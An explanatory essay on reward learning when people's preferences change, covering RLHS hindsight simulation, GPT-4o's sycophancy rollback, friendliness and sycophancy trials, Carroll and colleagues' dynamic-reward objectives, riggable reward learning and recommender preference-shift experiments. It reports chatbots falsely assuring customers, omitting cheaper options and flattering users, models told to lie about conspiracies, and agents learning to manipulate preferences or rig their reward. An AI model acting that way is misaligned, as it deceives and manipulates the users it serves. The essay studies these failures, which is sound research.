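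In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update after users complained of flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. According to the news report *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had found the model slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because users in trials had rated it well.

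Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose asking for the rating later. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so they simulate them. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), and in their main example it works like this:

1. A simulated customer who needs a certain feature asks the chatbots of two online stores about three products. The chatbots can see the full specifications, but the customer can't.
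2. After each conversation, the customer buys one product or none.
3. A language model acting as a "world model" supplies the outcome, such as whether the television has the feature.
4. The customer, also played by a language model, compares the two stores' service in the light of what happened.
5. The comparison answers train the chatbot by DPO, or by fitting a reward model and training on its scores.

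Ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step, so the customer has to predict the outcome from what the chatbot said. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the cheapest television has the feature she needs. If buying a television with the feature is worth 1 to her and buying one without it is worth −1, this television is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. If the chatbot assures her that it has the feature, she expects a value of 1, and an immediate rating rewards the chatbot for that. Ratings given in hindsight would average −0.4.

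The world model doesn't have to be accurate to remove this incentive. If it wrongly puts the chance at 50%, the television's value is calculated as 0, but this error is the same whatever the chatbot claimed. A false assurance therefore can't improve the rating by changing the prediction. The chatbot can improve the rating only by changing what the customer does.

Liang and colleagues scored a purchase as −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise, they divided the lowest price of any suitable product by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. They used a separate reward model to train Llama 2, the 7-billion-parameter model from the discounting experiments. Immediate feedback produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average purchase score of −0.71, so customers would have done better on average to buy nothing. With hindsight, satisfaction was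 only 0.41, but the purchase score rose to 0.18. The purchase score was still 0.12 when the small model simulated the outcomes itself.

#### What people thought before and after

They then tested chatbots trained in both ways on 200 people recruited online. Each person received a shopping requirement, questioned one chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

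| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first ratings would have no reason to prefer either chatbot, but the second ratings differ by more than a point. The researchers told people what they needed, so the fall from 3.74 to 2.65 is a fairly clear example of new information changing a rating while the goal stays the same.

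The study used ten shopping scenarios without real money, and people chose from set questions with prepared answers. The training feedback came entirely from a language model. The researchers checked it by having 30 people judge each of ten other scenarios, and the model agreed with the majority every time. But ten scenarios are too few to rule out a true agreement rate of 75%. The missing facts also existed before the purchase, so a rater with access to the specifications could have caught the false claims without simulation. Hindsight is more useful when nobody can look up the results of the advice in advance.

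*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, a 2026 paper, takes hindsight from the user's next message, which is easier to collect. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a longer answer and complains, the method gives the complaint to the model and recalculates the probability of each word in its original reply. Words that become less likely probably contributed to the problem, so training discourages them. This can quickly correct a misunderstood request, but a user who hasn't yet acted on the advice can't complain about its consequences.

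### What hindsight leaves out

Hindsight corrects the rater's beliefs about what a reply will lead to. RLHS still assumes a fixed reward, because its mathematics treats the person's preferences as constant and hidden from the chatbot. If someone rates a reply lower because she has stopped enjoying warmth, the method can't distinguish that change from a bad outcome.

The person also sees the result of only one choice. In a failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The specifications listed one at $950 and another at $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and had no reason to complain, since it had adjustable racks and she never heard about the cheaper one. Like that of the user who never tries documentaries, her feedback couldn't show what she had missed. The researchers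 also tried revealing the outcomes for all the products, which avoids this problem in a simulation but is rarely possible in real life.

How far ahead the simulation looks matters too. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. A career decision could need a much longer simulation than a television.

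Even complete and accurate knowledge of an outcome can mislead raters if the outcome depended on luck. Suppose travel insurance costs $50 and covers a 5% chance of a $5,000 medical bill. Uninsured travellers would pay $250 in bills on average, so the insurance is good value, saving them an average of $200 after its price. But 95 out of 100 travellers come home healthy and would have been $50 better off without it. If each traveller compares "buy insurance" with "don't buy insurance" by what happened on that trip, "don't buy insurance" wins 95% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry fit then scores it 2.9 higher, because the comparisons record which advice won but not by how much. Travellers who considered the risk before leaving would have given better answers. A developer could reduce this error by showing raters the whole range of likely outcomes instead of one.

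### Liking less while wanting more

Repeated use can change ratings even when no advice turns out badly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that behave like friends, for example by joking, expressing emotions and showing a personal interest in the user. They added an adjustable signal to the internal calculations of Llama 3.1 70B to make five versions, from cold and formal to very friendly, and randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or government policy.

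After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead was 4 points. Ratings of the friendly versions had fallen by 0.17 points per session, while those of the cold versions had risen by 0.19. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two and stayed steady. A reward learned from first conversations would overstate how much people continue to enjoy friendliness, though it would still correctly rank the friendly versions above the cold ones after a month.

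The researchers also asked people every week how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. This sadness was about 6 points higher for the friendly versions. It rose by 1.9 points a week on average across all versions, and faster for the friendlier ones, even as people felt less understood. People who had used the friendly versions also said they were more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Yet compared with four weeks using a cold version, four weeks with a friendly one had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health.

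Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between liking, the pleasure of an experience, and wanting, the urge to continue it. They classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. Random variation would put some people in that group anyway, so the comparison between versions is more informative. About one more person fell into the group for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a cold one (one-sided p = .025).

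The measure of wanting has weaknesses. It was a single question, and the rise came mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. The researchers also let them say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were twice those in a separate group of 1,506 people who had used a chatbot only once, but the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two groups at random.

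Participants rated a new conversation each day, so the study can't show whether they would have revised their view of an old one. They may have learned that the friendliness was repetitive, or got used to it, as in the model of hedonic adaptation. A developer who wanted to use later feedback would also have to choose between ratings of enjoyment, which would favour less friendliness than first impressions do, and the wish to keep talking, which would favour more.

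### Approval and regret

A person can also act on bad advice and never think less of it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could weaken people's own judgement in one of three ways:

- distorting their beliefs about reality
- making value judgements for them
- taking over decisions that should reflect their values

For example, some users asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner and sent them unchanged. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations, and more than 95% of its severity ratings were within one level of a human's.

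In 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, the severe form of each risk appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. The researchers also studied a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In that set, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

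The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had happened. Where users seemed to have acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs, approval was well below average. Some had sent messages the chatbot wrote and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". But where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, approval was still above average. In the 1.5 million conversations, some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief.

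Hindsight feedback would help with the regretted messages but not with the false beliefs. A user who thinks events have confirmed a conspiracy will rate the chatbot well both before and after acting on that belief. The simulated outcomes in RLHS avoid this only if the world model produces something she accepts as evidence against it.

The comparison between approval and regret is weakened by how the researchers defined harmful actions. The classifier often identified an action as harmful because the user expressed regret in the same conversation, which partly explains the low approval in that group. Anyone who regretted a message a month later and didn't return to say so would be missing. Users also chose whether to leave a rating, each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Sharma and colleagues note that some people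 may want to defer to a chatbot.

The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. For each of 360 artificial prompts, they generated 32 replies and used the reward model to pick the best from larger and larger sets of them. Picking from larger sets didn't change the share of risky replies much. So the reward model didn't strongly favour risky replies, as the users' ratings might suggest it would, but it didn't protect against them either.

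A reply can also change the standards by which someone later judges it. In an experiment with live conversations, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared flattering and less flattering replies to people describing a personal conflict. Flattery raised people's ratings of the replies' quality by 0.38 points and their belief that they were in the right by 1.06, and it lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 0.51. If the relationship then ends, someone convinced that she was right may count that as a good outcome.

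Other effects may never affect ratings because people don't connect them with the chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers measured how helpful people found the chatbot, what they did with its advice, and how satisfied they were with their social lives. The effect in the paper's title is on time spent with other people, and a user who finds her friends more tiring than before has no obvious reason to rate a chatbot's reply lower.

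## When the AI system changes what the person wants

The beer drinker who moved from lager to stout would have changed preference no matter what the developer did. But an AI system affects what people see and do, and training pushes it towards whatever earns a high reward. If a person would be easier to satisfy if they wanted something else, training can favour actions that change what they want.

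### A reward for every state of mind

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of reinforcement learning to cover this. The standard model, a Markov decision process, consists of situations, actions, the probabilities of what each action leads to, and one reward function. Their dynamic-reward version adds the person's cognitive state θ, which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events. Each action can change both the situation s and the cognitive state:

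(s_t, θ_t) → (s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}) with probability T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can be good under one and bad under another. Since θ covers beliefs and moods as well as wants, the model doesn't separate a change in what someone knows from a change in what they want. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change of reward, but they expect current reward-learning methods to mix the two.

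The main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state.

| | System shows conspiracy content | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original reward | −100 | 10 |
| Bob's altered reward | 100 | −100 |

The original Bob never wants to see such content, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while the altered Bob always wants to see it.

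Suppose the system maximises real-time reward, which scores each step by Bob's reward function at that moment. The first exposure scores −100, because Bob still has his original reward function, and each later exposure scores 100. Over H steps, constant exposure earns −100 + 100(H − 1), while doing nothing earns 10H. Doing nothing earns more over two steps (20 against 0), but exposure earns more over three (100 against 30) and over ten (800 against 100). The system doesn't need a separate goal of altering Bob, because his reactions are part of the environment in which it learns to earn reward.

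Carroll and colleagues prove a more general theorem. Suppose a person has two possible rewards, the result of every action is certain, and some action permanently switches the person from one reward to the other. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the switch than it ever could without it, then over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward makes the switch. The gain recurs at every later step, so it eventually outweighs any one-time loss from switching. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he recovers when the exposure stops, but the same reasoning applies. If each later exposure were worth only 11 to the altered Bob, 1 more than doing nothing is worth to the original Bob, exposure would still earn more total reward over any horizon longer than 111 steps.

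Someone could accept this result and say that if the numbers are right, Bob really is better off as a conspiracy theorist. That argument assumes that 100 points to one Bob can make up for 100 points lost by the other. Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples shows what this assumption can lead to:

| | System influences the person | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 5 |
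| Altered reward | 20 | 25 |

Doing nothing scores 5 points higher than influencing the person under both rewards. Yet over three steps, doing nothing throughout earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The altered person scores everything 20 points higher, so real-time reward favours influence that the person rejects in either state.

A system cannot learn those 20 points from comparison answers, because the points cancel out, as they did for the novice and the seasoned beer drinker. If both of the altered Bob's rewards were 200 lower, for example, he would give the same comparison answers, but altering him would never earn the system more reward. Systems trained on clicks or viewing time have a common scale across states, but it measures engagement, and people who are more engaged are not necessarily better off.

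### Which self does a fixed reward serve?

When a person's preferences change, a developer who optimises one fixed reward doesn't specify which of those preferences it should represent. Carroll and colleagues try to work this out by comparing common training methods with explicit objectives in their model. The matches they draw are interpretations, and each depends on simplifying assumptions.

They see recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning as close to real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants when clicking. If a developer instead learns a reward once and then trains on it over long simulated conversations, the result resembles serving the initial self:

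Σ R_θ₀(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

This protects the original Bob, who never sees the content. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns his reward, the best policy under that reward is to keep showing him the content. If he recovered, the system would draw him back in, against the wishes he then had. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Learning the reward again later might not help, because if the system had kept Bob in the altered state, he would give the same answers as before. They also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them without it.

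A system that serves the initial self can still have a reason to change what a person wants. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek has the ambition, above all others, to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. By his initial reward, the assistant should encourage him and keep encouraging him. Once he is a poet, he hates the life and values each further step at −10. The assistant has changed what he wants because the outcome he first wanted comes with a state of mind in which he no longer wants it. If the assistant followed real-time reward instead, which had such bad results for Bob, it would leave Derek alone.

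Standard chatbot training, in their view, resembles serving the final self:

Σ R_θ_H(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

where θ_H is the person's state at the end. A rater reads a whole reply before judging it, so any persuasion in the reply has already had its effect. For Bob, a single exposure is enough to make influence pay, since the altered Bob values it at 100 and the original Bob values doing nothing at only 10. The original Bob's objection never enters the sum. Flattery, an air of authority and leaving out unwelcome information could all earn reward in the same way. Hindsight ratings also rely on a later self, although one who knows more about the consequences.

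The final-self interpretation treats each word or part of a word in a reply as a separate step, and assumes that raters return to the same state of mind before reading each new reply. If a whole reply counts as one step, the same training looks more like maximising the person's immediate reward, and Carroll and colleagues list it under both headings. The judgements used in training also usually come from paid raters, so the incentive is to persuade raters, and users are affected only if the same things persuade them.

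### Eight objectives and their failings

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might choose deliberately. The table shows what the AI system should do under each one for Bob, starting from his original state with at least three steps left, and for Derek.

| Objective | Whose reward counts | Bob | Derek | Main failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Altered | Left alone | Favours creating selves who give high scores |
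| Final | The person at the end | Altered | Pushed into poetry | Ignores everyone but the last self |
| Initial | The person at the start | Left alone | Pushed into poetry | Can lock in old wants |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Left alone | Pushed into poetry | Cannot aim for better wants than the person would have developed anyway |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Left alone | Left alone | Forbids welcome changes too |
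| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Left alone | Pushed into poetry | Misses delayed harm |
| Privileged | One self that the developer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Somebody has to justify the pick |
| Unanimous improvement | Every self the person could become | Left alone | Left alone | Often allows only inaction |

Oddly, the best policy for Derek under the final-self objective encourages him at every step except the last. Stopping then presumably brings back his old ambition, so the self who judges the outcome admires the life he hated as a poet.

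Natural shifts and constrained real-time reward both depend on how the person would have changed if the system had done nothing. Natural shifts evaluates the system's behavior using the preferences the person would have had later. This allows for ordinary growth, but Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet, so the system still pushes him to become one. Constrained real-time reward avoids this by requiring the person's states to follow the same course as they would if the system did nothing. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the only policy that meets this requirement is to do nothing.

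Looking only one step ahead keeps the system from changing what a person wants in order to get more reward later, but it also makes the system ignore later harms. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline earns a click now but makes the user distrust the recommendations afterwards. A system with a longer horizon would learn to avoid such headlines, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. However, a longer horizon might also let a system learn how to make people addicted.

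It can be hard to tell whether a system plans only one step ahead. Suppose a video service always recommends the video with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session, then retrains its predictions on the results. The service chooses only the next video each time, but its predictions include the effects of its later recommendations. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning for the whole session.

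A privileged reward could be the one a person would have if fully informed and thinking clearly. Nobody can observe that version of the person, so the developer has to decide what they would want. Acting on even a well-chosen reward can lead the person to stop holding it, as happens with Derek's ambition.

Unanimous improvement, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, is their own proposal. The system may act only if its policy is at least as good as inaction by the reward of every self the person could become:

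EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by θ. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that it couldn't improve for one self without making it worse for another. Their example is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The cook would rather have been encouraged to cook and the teacher to teach, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

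Such agreement is rare in their other examples. For Bob and Derek, the rule permits only inaction. The rule also lets selves that the system would never create veto its actions. If some policy could turn a patient against medicine, that possible self could veto medical advice that all the patient's other selves would welcome. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either accept systems that do very little or decide which kinds of influence are legitimate.

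### Can the system steer what it learns?

So far we have assumed that the developer knew each self's reward. In practice a system has to learn the reward, and it may keep learning while it acts. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study systems that learn and act at the same time in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to aim for and treats the answer as final. A banker's goals are easier to achieve, so success as a banker gives a reward of 10 and success as a doctor gives a reward of 1.

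If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who knows this can choose the reward by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. In an unriggable process, the learner's policy π makes no difference to the reward it expects to end up with:

Σ P(history | π) × E[R | history] is the same for every π

An uninfluenceable learning process meets a stricter condition. Facts about the world determine the reward, and the learner's actions can only reveal those facts.

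| What the child knows about the parents' answers | Type of process |
|---|---|
| They agree, but on either career with equal chance | Uninfluenceable |
| Each says "banker" or "doctor" with equal chance, independently | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

When the parents answer independently, the child has an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks. But if the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask still determines which reward it gets.

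That remaining influence can matter a lot. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded for the other side's win instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is far easier than winning, so the program should still make the swap to maximize its reward.

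A riggable process can also lead a learner to choose an action that is worse according to every reward it might end up with. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1. The child would still ask her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get as a doctor. Yet asking the father would have been better according to both the banker's reward and the doctor's.

Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents in a small grid with a parent on either side, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent learned not to ask them. Without an answer, it gave each career a 50% chance, so it went for the money and expected a reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Its true reward was −0.1, because the money was worth nothing when the parents' answer was "doctor".

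Their remedy is to define the reward by what would have happened under some fixed policy. In their example, a system told to maximise the reward that someone will write in a sealed envelope in an hour can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward the person would have written had the system never been switched on, tampering with the envelope achieves nothing. For Bob, this would mean that the system serves the wants he would have had without it, much as it would when his preferences shift naturally. The developer then has to estimate what those wants would have been.

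Neither condition protects the person from being changed. If the developer learns a reward from Derek and then fixes it, the reward is uninfluenceable because nothing the assistant does can alter it, but the assistant still pushes him into poetry. The conditions also conflict with keeping a reward up to date. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the system runs will almost certainly be riggable. Giving more weight to recent answers helps the reward keep up with a person's changing tastes, but it also gives a system that plans far enough ahead a reason to affect those answers.

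### Experiments with simulated people

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested whether a recommender would learn to change its users' preferences. The users were simulated, so the researchers knew their preferences at every step. After each choice, a user's preferences shifted towards ones that the recommender seemed likely to satisfy. The researchers also made users with certain preferences choose more predictably, so the recommender could get more engagement by shifting users towards those preferences.

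They compared a myopic recommender with one trained over a longer horizon. They also trained a version of each that penalized unwanted shifts in preferences by adding two scores to the objective. The first score used users' initial preferences to judge the items they chose. The second used the preferences they would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random, as a stand-in for having no recommender.

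| Recommender | Score by current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender produced the most engagement and concentrated users' tastes in one region. What they chose there had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The myopic recommender shifted users' tastes in the same way, but less strongly. The penalty reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30% and greatly improved the other two scores. Some improvement was expected because the penalised versions were trained on those scores.

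A real service can't see its users' preferences, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 recorded sessions. They used it both to train new recommenders and to evaluate them. The model correctly rated the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it estimated the total of the unpenalised recommender's three scores at 7.17, when the true total was 3.36. An audit based on such a model could identify the worse system and still understate how bad it is.

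The experiment shows that training can produce this kind of influence when it increases the system's reward. The researchers chose a setting where it would, so the experiment doesn't show much about how often such influence increases reward in reality. They also don't promise that the results carry over to real users.

### Experiments with real people

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied how talking to an AI affects whom people want to talk to next. In two experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with a human or an AI, but the researchers then assigned them a partner at random for five minutes of text chat. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The analysis covered 529 people who talked to an AI and 415 who talked to a human.

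People rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had chosen an AI. Yet talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one again, including those who had asked for a human. In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI for about five minutes a day over 28 days, and their preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans. The shift appeared only when conversations turned personal, which makes it less likely that people were just getting used to chatbots.

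These may be changes in belief. Beforehand, people expected humans to give more emotional support than AI. Someone who finds the AI more supportive than expected can still want good support but choose a different way to get it. She would then be learning, and her later answer would be better evidence of her reward. To test this, researchers could give people accurate information about the AI's support before they chose, perhaps by letting them read other people's conversations. If talking to the AI still shifted their choices just as much, new information would be a less likely explanation.

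An experiment on conspiracy theories comes closer to Bob's case. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could substantially raise or lower average belief. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and collaborative than those who heard the case against, and they reported more trust in AI. Training on those ratings would reward the misleading version, as the final-self objective does with Bob.

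Later corrections reversed the increase, so the new beliefs were not self-protecting in the way Bob's altered state was. Costello and colleagues also measured what people believed rather than what they wanted to see. The researchers instructed the model to mislead people, so the experiment shows that a model can influence people in this way, but not that training for approval would produce the behaviour.

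In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendlier chatbots left people more interested in AI companionship. Both appeal and attachment peaked at moderate friendliness, so a developer who chose the most appealing version would also tend to choose one that people get attached to, even without intending to. The researchers also measured friendliness in 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that it rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 was moderately friendly by the standards of the trial. The cause of this rise is unclear, since companies may have made their models friendlier on purpose.

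### When influence is welcome

People often go to a teacher or therapist because they want to change. A pupil who finds novels dull may hope to learn to enjoy them, and a patient may want to stop craving reassurance. An AI tutor or therapy chatbot that never changed what its users want would sometimes fail to help them.

Carroll and colleagues make the difficulty precise with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, a nudge is worth −100 to her and being left alone is worth 10. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic, values a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Because these numbers are the same as Bob's, any rule based only on the rewards and how they change must treat Bob and Diana alike, even though many people would approve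 of the trainer and object to the conspiracy content.

Asking for the person's approval doesn't separate Diana's case from Bob's either. Carroll and colleagues discuss Paul and Sunstein's proposal that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Diana's nudge passes this test, but so does Bob's exposure. Pettigrew's stricter proposal is that people should agree both before and after the nudge that it is beneficial, and both cases fail this test under the rewards given.

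The two cases must differ in something the rewards leave out. Diana may have installed the trainer because she wanted help with moments like this one, while Bob never asked to be persuaded. The trainer may also tell her the truth about exercise, whereas the conspiracy content misleads Bob. A developer could record such facts by asking people in advance which changes they would welcome and by checking whether the system deceived them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not explicitly represent people's preferences about their own future preferences.

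*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes including one such preference, that a system should change people only within limits. It treats change itself as natural and focuses on changes that are large or fast and come mainly from the system. A developer would compare how a person's preferences are expected to develop under the system and under a baseline policy, then limit both the total difference and its growth at each step. Where preferences can't be observed, the comparison can use people's choices in a fixed set of situations. For example, a developer could ask users of a tutor and similar people without one the same comparison questions.

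Such limits would let a tutor gradually develop a pupil's interest in novels, which a ban on all influence would forbid. But a limit strict enough to protect Bob from a sudden conversion would also slow a patient's recovery from a phobia, unless the developer set different limits for different kinds of change. What counts as influence also depends on the baseline. If the pupil would have lost interest in reading without the tutor, then keeping her interested counts as influencing her.
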